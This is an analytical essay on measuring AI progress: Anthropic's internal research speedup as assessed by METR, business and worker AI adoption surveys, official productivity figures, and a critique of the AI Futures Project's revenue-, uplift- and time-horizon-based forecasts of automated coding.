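| Quarter | Code per contributor | Researcher output | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.2× |
| January to March 2026 | 5.8× | 2.4× | 1.4× |
| April to June 2026 | 8× | 2.8× | 1.5× |

If AI had caused the whole acceleration, the effect should have started small and grown. But a faster pace from October 2025 onwards fits Anthropic's index about as well, and the model predicts a gain of only 20% at that point. The mismatch is worse than the table suggests, because research takes months to reach a finished AI model. An AI model that staff began using in late 2025 depended on work from earlier that year, when code output was even lower.

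So something other than AI probably started the acceleration, as METR also believes. Part of the acceleration may be an illusion, because a relatively slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 makes the later pace look faster. AI's contribution is much more plausible for the middle of 2026. The last column averages about 1.4×, which matches METR's figure for all developers. If code output doubled again by October, the prediction would be about 1.8×.

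Forecasters had expected a smaller speedup. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had predicted only 1.15× to 1.3× in 2026. Anthropic's report on Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment, estimated at least 1.5×. The low forecasts and Redwood's low guess for uplift come from the same reasoning, so METR's result is evidence against both.

### Beyond well-specified tasks

METR's conclusion applies to tasks with clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. METR says the link between performance on these tasks and broader capability is uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so even the trend on these tasks is getting harder to measure.

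Models have improved very quickly at tightly defined research tasks. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about 3× in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. Anthropic warns that these figures don't translate into faster training of real models, because they depend on how much the starting code can be improved. People using better models also gain less than the models themselves do. In METR's pilot on a similar task, participants were 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6.

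Choosing what to work on is a better test of whether the gains extend further. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction, and asked several models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how each session turned out then judged the answers. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The trend is encouraging, but a researcher who always followed the model would often replace a good plan with a worse one.

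Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks at Anthropic also rose, by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A Claude model judged which sessions succeeded, partly by whether the user had to correct the agent. Users who trust an agent more may check it less, which would raise the measured rate even if the agent's work had not improved. Still, these are real tasks without clear specifications, and a 50-point rise is too large to dismiss.

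Faster work on such tasks leaves a laboratory's other limits in place. Anthropic says human review of code has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas and new projects than the company can pursue. Experiments that take an afternoon to set up instead of two days may still have to wait for computers, and they may fail as often as before.

A direct measure of research would count the improvements that hold up. AI developers already estimate how much each new algorithm reduces the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Adding up these savings each quarter would show whether better tools produce better models, without relying on lines of code or on how fast staff feel they are working. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but the company redacted them along with other evidence.

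## Adoption and productivity across the economy

AI use across whole countries is growing far more slowly than benchmark scores or AI revenue. The share of US businesses that use AI doubles about every 21 months, while the share of workers who use it takes at least four years to double. AI's effect on national output per hour is still too small to distinguish from other influences on the official figures.

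### How fast adoption is growing

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% did by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question, and the new series rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Growth was faster after February than over the winter, a few months after spending on coding agents took off, but results vary by a percentage point or more from one survey to the next.

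The Bureau changed its wording again in October, after an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI". Willison (2026) wondered in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* whether this would affect the answers. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new wording seems to have made little difference.

The longest US series on workers' use of generative AI comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who ask a national sample four times a year whether they use it for their job. The share who do rose from 33.3% in August 2024 to 45.2% in May 2026, according to their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, then fell to 40.5% in August, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

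In the European Union, 13.5% of enterprises used AI in 2024 and 20% in 2025, with Denmark at 42% and Romania at 5.2%, according to Eurostat figures reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). In Finland, one of the leaders, the share rose 17 points in a year to 55% in 2026, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

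| Series | Start | End | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses, AI in producing goods or services | 3.7%, September 2023 | About 10%, October 2025 | 17 months |
| US businesses, AI in any function | 17.3%, November 2025 | 24.6%, October 2026 | 21 months |
| US workers, generative AI | 33.3%, August 2024 | 45.2%, May 2026 | 4 years |
| US workers, including the latest survey | 33.3%, August 2024 | 40.5%, August 2026 | 7 years |
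| EU enterprises | 13.5%, 2024 | 20%, 2025 | 21 months |
| Finnish enterprises | 38%, 2025 | 55%, 2026 | 22 months |

Even the fastest of these takes four times as long to double as METR's time horizon.

The 4.7-point drop among workers in August is hard to explain. Each recent survey covered roughly 3,500 workers, and chance would rarely produce a change of more than about 2.3 points between two simple random samples of that size. Weighting the answers adds some error, and a change in who responded could account for the rest of the drop. Business adoption kept rising over the same summer, so a real decline in AI use seems unlikely.

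### Why surveys disagree

American surveys from about the same time put adoption anywhere between 10% and 78%.

| Who answered | What counted as use | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses (Census Bureau) | AI in producing goods or services | October 2025 | 10% |
| Businesses (Census Bureau) | AI in any function | November 2025 | 17% |
| The same, weighted by employees | AI in any function | Winter 2025–26 | 32% |
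| Executives, weighted by employees | Any AI at the firm | November 2025 | 78% |
| Workers (Federal Reserve) | Generative AI on the job | October 2025 | 25% |
| Workers (Bick and colleagues) | Generative AI for the job | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers (Gallup) | AI at least a few times a year | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Workers (Census Bureau) | AI for at least one of 11 tasks | March 2026 | 55% |

Question wording explains much of the range in adoption estimates. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that only about a fifth of European firms with AI use it in production. Uses in marketing and administration are more common, and the Census Bureau's old question missed them. Eurostat also shows firms a list of eight technologies, which probably reminds some of them of software they would not otherwise have considered AI. The St. Louis Fed researchers used the European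 pattern to predict that 45% of US firms would report some use of AI in October 2025. Only 17% did so in response to the broader US question, so its wording may still miss a lot of AI use.

How firms are weighted matters as much. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026), and they adopt AI more often than smaller firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that weighting firms by their number of employees raised the Census Bureau's figure from 18% to 32%. The 78% in the table also counts everyone at a firm that uses AI, including people who don't use it themselves. Allen treats it as an upper bound on the share of workers with access.

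Surveys of workers differ mainly in how much AI use they require to count someone as a user. *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (The Common Sense, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that 50% of US workers use AI at work, but only 13% use it daily. The Census Bureau found the highest share, 55%, when it prompted people with specific tasks (*About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's figure of one in four, reported by The Washington Times (2026), is the lowest.

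Growth rates are therefore reliable only within a single survey series that kept the same question. For example, joining the Census Bureau's old and new series would make adoption appear to rise by 70% in a month.

### The ceiling at 100%

Adoption can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't exceed 100%. At its recent growth rate, the share of US businesses using AI would pass 100% in the spring of 2030, so growth has to slow before then, however fast models improve. On an ordinary S-curve, the odds of adoption, s/(1 − s), where s is the share of businesses using AI, grow at a constant rate. Those odds rose from 0.21 to 0.33 between November 2025 and October 2026, or about 65% a year. If that rate continued, half of US businesses would use AI around the end of 2028 and 90% in 2033.

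Once nearly everyone has adopted AI, total use can grow only through use per person:

total use = number of workers × share who use AI × use per user

The time each user spends with AI at work has risen slowly so far. Between August 2024 and May 2026, the share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%, and the share of all work hours in which people used it rose from about 4.1% to 6.3%, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Dividing the share of hours by the share of workers suggests that users spent about 14.5% of their working time with AI at the start of the period and about 16.1% at the end.

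Token use at Google's API more than quadrupled in a year, which is hard to reconcile with those hours unless much of the growth came from more computing per hour or from software running unattended. The time people can spend with AI is limited, like adoption, but that limit doesn't apply to unattended agents, which is one reason token counts can keep growing long after adoption has levelled off.

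Existing users could still do much more with AI. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who perform them. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users. This suggests that use deepens with practice, although the most enthusiastic people may also have started first.

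### From a user's gain to a national one

Bick, Blandin and Deming also ask people who used generative AI in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed without it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* reports that these hours, counting non-users as zero, equaled 1.41% of all work hours in November 2024 and 2.17% in May 2026. The August figure was 2.1%.

To get from hours to output, one multiplies three numbers:

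gain in output = share of workers using AI × share of their time saved × share of that time turned into output

In May, 39.2% of workers used AI. Time savings averaged 2.17% of work hours across all workers, which is 5.5% for those who used AI (2.17 / 39.2), or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. The Census Bureau's worker survey had similar results: a quarter of recent users saved less than an hour, and another 31% saved one to two hours.

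The third number is the least certain. In a survey of small-business workers, 59% of AI users said they put the time into more or better work, 28% avoided overtime and 23% took breaks or dealt with personal matters, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's *Half of small business workers use AI*. These are shares of people, not of hours, and people could give several answers. Using 59% as a rough guess gives

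0.392 × 0.055 × 0.59 ≈ 0.013

or a gain of 1.3% in national output. (Avoided overtime would also raise output per hour, if employers record the shorter hours.)

| Where one looks | Gain |
|---|---|
| Work that people do with AI | 26% less time, or 1.34× the speed |
| All of a user's working time | 5.5% saved |
| All workers' time | 2.2% saved |
| National output | 1.3% more |

The first row is based on hours worked. Work done with AI took 6.3% of all working time and would have taken about 8.5% without it. People work a third faster with AI, but this adds little to the national total because users spend only a sixth of their working time with it, most workers don't use it in a given week, and some of the time saved isn't spent on more work.

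If everyone used AI the way current users do, the productivity gain would rise from 1.3% to only about 3.2%. If the number of users stayed the same but they saved a fifth of their time, the gain would reach 4.6%.

Time saved per user has barely changed, however. Dividing hours saved by the share of workers who use AI for their job gives 4.5% in November 2024 and 4.8% in May 2026. Over those 18 months, METR's time horizon grew about 18-fold, assuming a doubling time of 131 days. This is one of the starkest gaps between a benchmark and an economic indicator, but two distortions exaggerate it. New users may be lighter users, which would lower the average even if every user saves more time than before. The survey's top answer is "more than 4" hours, so someone whose weekly saving grows from 5 hours to 20 gives the same answer both times.

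That cap could leave out much of the time saved. Suppose 2% of workers save 20 hours a week and the researchers count each of them as saving five. The missing 15 hours would come to 0.75% of all work hours, equal to a third of the measured time savings. Software developers are the workers most likely to save more than the cap, and their work most resembles the benchmarks.

Workers could also be overestimating how much time AI saves them. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them 20% of their time when it had slowed them down. If office workers misjudge their savings even half as badly, most of the estimated 2.2% would disappear.

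### What firms and pay records show

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not changed productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. Because some of the firms don't use AI, the share of AI-using firms that noticed a productivity effect could be higher than one in ten, but it is at most about one in seven. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year.

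Platformer's *The AI productivity paradox* cites a survey of 4,454 chief executives by the accounting firm PwC, which found that 56% were getting no benefit from AI, while 12% said it had both raised revenue and cut costs. In another survey Platformer describes, more than 40% of executives said AI saved them over eight hours a week, while two thirds of ordinary staff said it saved them two hours or less. Executives may overestimate their own savings. Some of the time they save may also be offset by the time other people in the company spend reviewing and correcting what AI produced.

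Comparisons between firms are more favourable. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for the business association Eurochambres, found that AI adoption was associated with higher labour productivity in Europe. The association was strongest for image recognition and process automation, so it provides little evidence about the language models that benchmarks track. Yotzov and colleagues also found that more productive firms use AI more, so the association may arise partly because higher productivity leads firms to adopt AI.

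*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to government data on pay and hours, which don't depend on workers judging their own output. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time, but neither their earnings nor their recorded hours changed measurably, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Pay is a slow and partial guide to output, because someone on a fixed salary can produce more without earning more. The data are good evidence that early chatbots changed little, but they stop in 2024, before coding agents became widely useful, so they are weak evidence about 2026.

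### The official productivity figures

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, and was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

The time savings reported in surveys are too small to explain most of the rise in growth from the old rate of 1.5% to 2.4%. They increased from 1.75% of work hours in August 2025 to 2.1% in August 2026. Even if people had turned every saved hour into output, AI would have added only about 0.35 points to the year's growth, or about two fifths of the rise. With 59% of the saved time put to work, AI's share of the rise would be less than a quarter.

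A contribution of that size is also close to the error in the statistics. The Bureau first estimated the year's growth at 2.1% and raised it to 2.4% a month later. That revision was almost as large as the most that AI's time savings could have added.

Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to productivity growth. St. Louis Fed researchers put the time savings workers reported, 1.6% of work hours, into a standard production model and estimated a productivity gain of up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release, according to Vistage, an executive coaching company. Spread over the period to mid-2025, that is about half a percentage point a year. Official productivity growth was 0.7 points a year faster than in 2015 to 2019, so AI could account for most of the acceleration if workers report their savings accurately. An Atlanta Fed working paper also found productivity gains and projected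 stronger ones in 2026, mainly in finance and highly skilled services, according to TechInformed.

Others still treat the gains as yet to come. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, writes that economists and policymakers expect AI spending to produce significant gains, and suggests that higher productivity could explain why firms hired so few people while output grew quickly. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) notes that productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic, so the improvement began before ChatGPT existed. Building AI also raises measured output before anyone uses it. Five large technology companies invested $412 billion in 2025, about 1.3% of US output, although the part spent on imported chips adds nothing to domestic production.

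Productivity figures by industry would help separate these causes. If AI use drives the growth, productivity should accelerate most in finance and professional services, where adoption is highest. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year, which fits that pattern but has many other possible explanations.

### Why the gains may come late

People use AI for only 5% to 6% of work hours, which is enough to explain why its effect on national productivity is small in 2026. The low usage still needs an explanation, given how well models score on benchmarks.

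*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) argues that firms benefit from a new general-purpose technology only after investing in new procedures, training and data, which statisticians mostly don't count as investment. Suppose five people at a firm of 100 spend a year reorganizing its work around AI. Statisticians count their hours but not what they build, so measured output per hour falls by 5%. When the new procedures start to work, output rises with no recorded investment behind it, and productivity looks higher than it is. The paper estimates that counting the missing investment related to computer hardware and software would have raised the level of US productivity in 2017 by about 16%.

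Many firms seem to be at an early stage. In a May 2026 survey of businesses in the central US, 34% said only a small share of employees used AI regularly and 25% were still testing it, according to the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption*. But the J-curve theory predicts weak results now and strong ones later, so weak results alone can't confirm it. Researchers can test the theory by checking whether the firms that reorganized first also show gains first.

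Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect diffusion to take decades because organizations, laws and habits change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The task data partly support this. Based on what AI can do, 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would be expected to use it, but only 16.8% do. The St. Louis researchers point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also find that adoption depends closely on how firms manage staff and whether they encourage AI use.

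However, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took, by Harvard's count. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that the number of users is a poor measure of adoption when most of them use AI rarely. Current figures support their argument, though agents that need less of a user's attention could change that quickly.

Work can also pile up at the steps AI doesn't speed up, which limits the gains for a whole organization just as it does within a single job. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, three times what the average American user reports. Yet about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck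 moves to later stages such as testing and checking. A longer list of ideas may still be useful if it lets scientists pick better ones, but the number of results will rise only as fast as laboratories can run experiments.

### Late statistics and free services

Defenders of larger estimates reply that the statistics are out of date and incomplete. The delay is a serious problem. The Danish records cover models from 2023 and 2024, and the American executives surveyed in November 2025 were reporting on the previous three years, during which the best models changed completely. If benchmark doubling times of about four months are right, a year-old result reflects models three doublings behind. But the surveys of workers are more recent, and they show the same slow growth.

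National accounts also leave out most of the value of free services. Most ChatGPT users don't pay, and when one of them uses it to plan a holiday or understand a diagnosis, measured output doesn't rise. These benefits may be large, but they go mostly to people at home. When an employee uses a free chatbot at work, any extra output should appear in their employer's sales. The unmeasured value of free services therefore can't explain why so few executives see an effect.

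It is harder to dismiss the possibility that official statistics miss productivity gains because they miss falling prices. Suppose a translation agency uses AI to deliver the same number of pages with half the staff, and competition forces it to halve its prices, so its sales revenue also halves. If statisticians record the price cut, they see the same output from half the labour, and measured productivity doubles. If they miss it, output seems to have halved along with the staff, and measured productivity doesn't change. This error is most likely in services such as law, consulting and software, where prices are hardest to compare from year to year and where people use AI most.

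## Fitting revenue and worker speedup to capability scores

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its *AI 2027* scenario, has made the most explicit attempt to connect benchmark scores, revenue and uplift. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate when AI will reach a milestone they call Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They make separate estimates from METR's time horizons, coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue, and find the three surprisingly similar.

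Each method needs a present value, a growth rate and a value at which AI would reach the milestone. Data can inform the first two, but the third is a guess. The group's original model used only time horizons. The group added the other two methods because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and because people disagree about whether the time-horizon trend will speed up.

### Ten times the revenue for every 15 points

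The AI Futures Project found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives

R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀) / 15)

where E is the leading score and R₀ is the revenue at a score of E₀. The model has ECI at 161 in August 2026 and rising by 15 points a year, so revenue should grow tenfold a year and double every 3.6 months. One doubling of revenue takes 4.5 points, and one doubling of time horizon takes about 5, so the formula makes revenue almost proportional to time horizon.

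Using ECI instead of the date makes the revenue forecast depend on how fast models improve. If data-centre construction slows and models improve more slowly as a result, the forecast falls.

The result depends on whose revenue you use. The next table covers the 22 months from the start of 2025 to the end of October 2026, during which ECI would have risen 27.5 points at the model's rate.

| Run-rate revenue | Growth in 22 months | Growth per year | ECI points per tenfold rise |
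|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 81× | 11× | 14 |
| OpenAI | 8× | 3.2× | 30 |
| Both combined | 20× | 5.2× | 21 |
| Whichever company was larger | 13.5× | 4.1× | 24 |

Only Anthropic's growth rate matches the formula. The last row starts with OpenAI's $6 billion and ends with Anthropic's $81 billion, which gives less than half that rate. This row is the most literal reading of "leading AI company", if that means the company with the most revenue.

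The AI Futures Project expects revenue growth to slow soon, so it assumes 5× to 7× a year rather than extrapolating the tenfold rate. It notes that revenue also depends on how much computing a company uses for customers and on its profit margin, which the formula leaves out. It also acknowledges that revenue may not be an exponential function of ECI at all. The 5× figure is close to the combined growth of the two companies, which is a better guide to the whole market. At 5× a year, a tenfold rise in revenue takes 17 months instead of 12.

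Anthropic's run rate grew even more slowly from the end of July to the end of October, at 2.4× a year. Three months are too few to reject a long-run trend, but so far the assumption has been a poor fit for data the authors hadn't seen.

### Whether ECI adds anything to the date

While ECI rises at a constant rate, it predicts revenue no better than the date does, because plotting revenue against ECI gives the same line as plotting it against time, with different labels on the axis. The two predictions differ only when ECI starts rising faster or slower.

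Epoch AI's best estimate is that ECI growth sped up in April 2024, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Under the formula, revenue growth should have risen from 3.6× to 10.8× a year. But the AI Futures Project says Anthropic's revenue had grown 10× a year for several years, and does not mention such an acceleration. OpenAI's revenue growth slowed from more than 10× in 2023 to about 3× in 2024.

This doesn't rule out a link, because OpenAI started 2023 with very little revenue, customers may take time to respond to better models, and the date of the ECI break is uncertain. But the clearest change of pace in the record doesn't support the formula.

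### How fast uplift grows

The second new method assumes that the gain from using AI, which is coding uplift u minus 1, grows exponentially. If the gain doubles every D months from a starting uplift of u₀, then after t months

u = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/D)

Anthropic's staff surveys put uplift at 1.25× with Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and at 4× with Mythos Preview, from April 2026. The gain therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12, in seven months:

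D = 7 × ln 2 / ln 12 ≈ 2 months

Uplift itself rose only 3.2-fold, a doubling time of 4.2 months. The two-month figure therefore isn't directly comparable with the doubling times of revenue or time horizon.

Mythos Preview is ahead of the long-run trend on Anthropic's version of ECI, so the AI Futures Project then replaces the model's release date with the date when that trend would have reached the same score. This raises D to about 3.5 months, which implies about 12.5 months of ordinary progress between the two models instead of seven.

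Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three authors, settled on 5 months, partly in deference to Eli Lifland and to Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, whose impression was that the gain was growing more slowly. The final figure is two and a half times the one calculated from the surveys, and the last part of the adjustment is based on opinion.

The surveys are also poorly matched. The 1.25× is a median from people chosen for being among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4× is a geometric mean from a later survey.

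The authors accept that staff probably exaggerate, but argue that the growth rate is still right unless the exaggeration has increased. This holds if staff overstate the gain, u − 1, by a constant factor. If they overstate u itself by a constant factor, the result changes a lot because the first answer is close to 1. Dividing both answers by 1.2 gives 1.04× and 3.33×, and D falls to 1.2 months. Dividing them by 1.5, roughly the overestimate in METR's first trial, puts the first answer below 1, so the gain has no doubling time.

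The present level of uplift is also uncertain. Kokotajlo estimates it at 2×, and the evidence ranges from 1.04× in METR's follow-up trial, a figure he treats as roughly a lower bound, to 4× in Anthropic's survey. He puts the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20×. The table shows how many months it would take to reach that level from different starting points.

| Uplift today | D = 2 months | D = 3.5 months | D = 5 months |
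|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 13 | 23 | 33 |
| 2× | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| 4× | 5 | 9 | 13 |

### How independent the three methods are

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently", and says the inputs were guesses made without working out the results first. This helps, but the uplift method alone can give anything from 5 to 33 months with seriously proposed inputs. Agreement between methods this flexible is weak evidence unless the inputs were fixed in advance by people who didn't know what answer to expect.

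The authors had been forecasting similar milestones for years and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They also acknowledge that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing inputs for the uplift method. Their overall median dates for Automated Coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, so the choice of forecaster seems to matter more than the choice of indicator.

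The three methods also share most of one model. Each helps determine how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need, and the same forecast of effective compute is then used to convert that amount into a date. If forecast effective compute grows too quickly, all three dates will tend to be too early, and they will still agree. The model also ties ECI directly to effective compute, and the correction to the uplift figures uses Anthropic's version of ECI.

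The AI Futures Project's comparison of reality with its *AI 2027* scenario shows less agreement. Overall progress was about 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, but uplift was much further behind than the other measures. The project says this is partly because it has since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

Another weakness of the time-horizon method is that models have much longer horizons on benchmarks than on real work. Naam compared the same models on both and found that, at an 80% success rate, horizons converted from ECI were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Closing a 33-fold gap takes five doublings, or about 22 months at 131 days each. Unless the forecast's required time horizon already allows for this gap, the time-horizon method should give a much later date and would no longer agree with the other two methods.

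### Too few changes to compare

Any two steadily rising series correlate, so the useful test is whether their growth rates change together. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has only three yearly growth rates since the start of 2024, each higher than the last. Even if ECI's yearly gains had also risen each year, the match would be weak evidence, because two unrelated lists of three numbers have the same order one time in six. With five yearly growth rates, the chance would be 1 in 120.

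Monthly or quarterly figures would give more data points, but not proportionally more information, because neighbouring periods share many of the same customers and models.

The benchmark series have the same problem. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores and noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones. Each pair may be versions of the same underlying model, so the chart would contain fewer independent observations than it appears to. dprkay also found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the scores quite well. METR's preferred trend is 1.9 times as fast, without a separate jump. The choice between these two fits changes any estimate of the uplift or revenue each point brings.

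### The November revision

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4%. Agreement between the three methods had therefore done little to make the forecast accurate. METR's estimate may be too high, but Lifland and colleagues changed their model rather than reject the estimate.

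The new analysis uses five simple methods, none of them based on revenue. It also uses a different milestone, an AI that could replace the best human researchers, not just the programmers. One method drops the assumption that an extra ECI point always raises uplift by the same factor. Lifland and colleagues conclude that the factor must have been growing recently, and extrapolate that growth. Davidson (2026) similarly argues in *Updates from METR report* that a moderate rise in ECI brought a large increase in the research labour AI provides.

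Much of the evidence for that increase is indirect. METR saw scores rising faster and judged that AI was the main cause, and forecasters then estimated how much uplift would explain the faster rise. These estimates can't confirm the benchmark trend because they are based on the benchmark scores.

The revision also casts doubt on the earlier correction from 2 months to 3.5. The August model treated Mythos Preview as ahead of the trend. If Anthropic's scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, Mythos was part of a new trend, and 3.5 months of progress at the old pace now takes 1.8 months. That is close to the original 2 months from the staff surveys and much shorter than the 5 months Kokotajlo chose.

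Revenue is harder to reconcile with the faster trend. Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay. If each point were equivalent to a point on Epoch AI's index, the August formula would predict revenue growth of 10^(29/15), or 86×, a year. Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, equivalent to 14× a year. The two indexes have different scales, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a formula fitted before the acceleration can't be applied unchanged to the newer scores.

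### Todd's search for a common acceleration

A simpler approach is to check whether the indicators sped up at the same time, without fitting one to another. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* did this in spring 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and concluded that it was too early to tell.

Mythos seemed to be on trend on Epoch AI's index, but on Anthropic's index it represented six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess was that the results differed because Anthropic's index contains more agentic and coding tasks. A reader replied that both results came from Anthropic's own scores, with one set converted to Epoch AI's scale. If so, the results were not independent measurements, and the conversion caused the difference.

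Revenue had accelerated more clearly, but Todd noted that this could simply reflect Anthropic's growing share of the combined total. Todd proposed watching whether Anthropic kept its faster pace after overtaking OpenAI, because only then would the acceleration apply to AI as a whole.

The uplift that staff reported doubled from 2× with Opus 4.6 to 4× with Mythos Preview. Todd thought these figures were too high, and noted that an uplift of about 1.6×, as Greenblatt estimated, would speed up overall progress only 1.2×. That was too little to explain the jump in Mythos's scores. Todd thought the jump more likely came from Anthropic catching up or from an unusually large training run.

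Several of these indicators have since moved, and in different directions.

| Indicator | Todd's reading in spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | Six months of progress in two | Rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 |
| Combined revenue | 8× a year | 5.9× a year, from January to October |
| Anthropic's revenue | About 10× a year | 2.4× a year, from August to October |
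| Uplift reported by Anthropic's staff | 4× | 12×, from informal polls |

Anthropic's scores and reported uplift kept rising quickly, while its revenue growth fell below even OpenAI's earlier rate. The August revenue formula predicts the opposite, though a delay of several months between better models and higher spending could explain the mismatch.

Todd also looked at the price of renting AI chips, which none of the AI Futures Project's three methods uses directly. The price of computing had usually fallen about 30% a year, but it rose 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. Todd argued that if AI can do more valuable work on each chip, companies will pay more to rent one. An Nvidia H100 chip cost around $2 an hour to rent, and Todd estimated that it could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, so its price could rise a lot before it matched the wages of people doing similar work.

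Rental prices have the advantage of not depending on benchmark scores or on staff judging their own speed. But they also rise when chip production falls behind demand or investors fund more data centres, so a price increase is evidence of better models only if supply and funding can't explain it.
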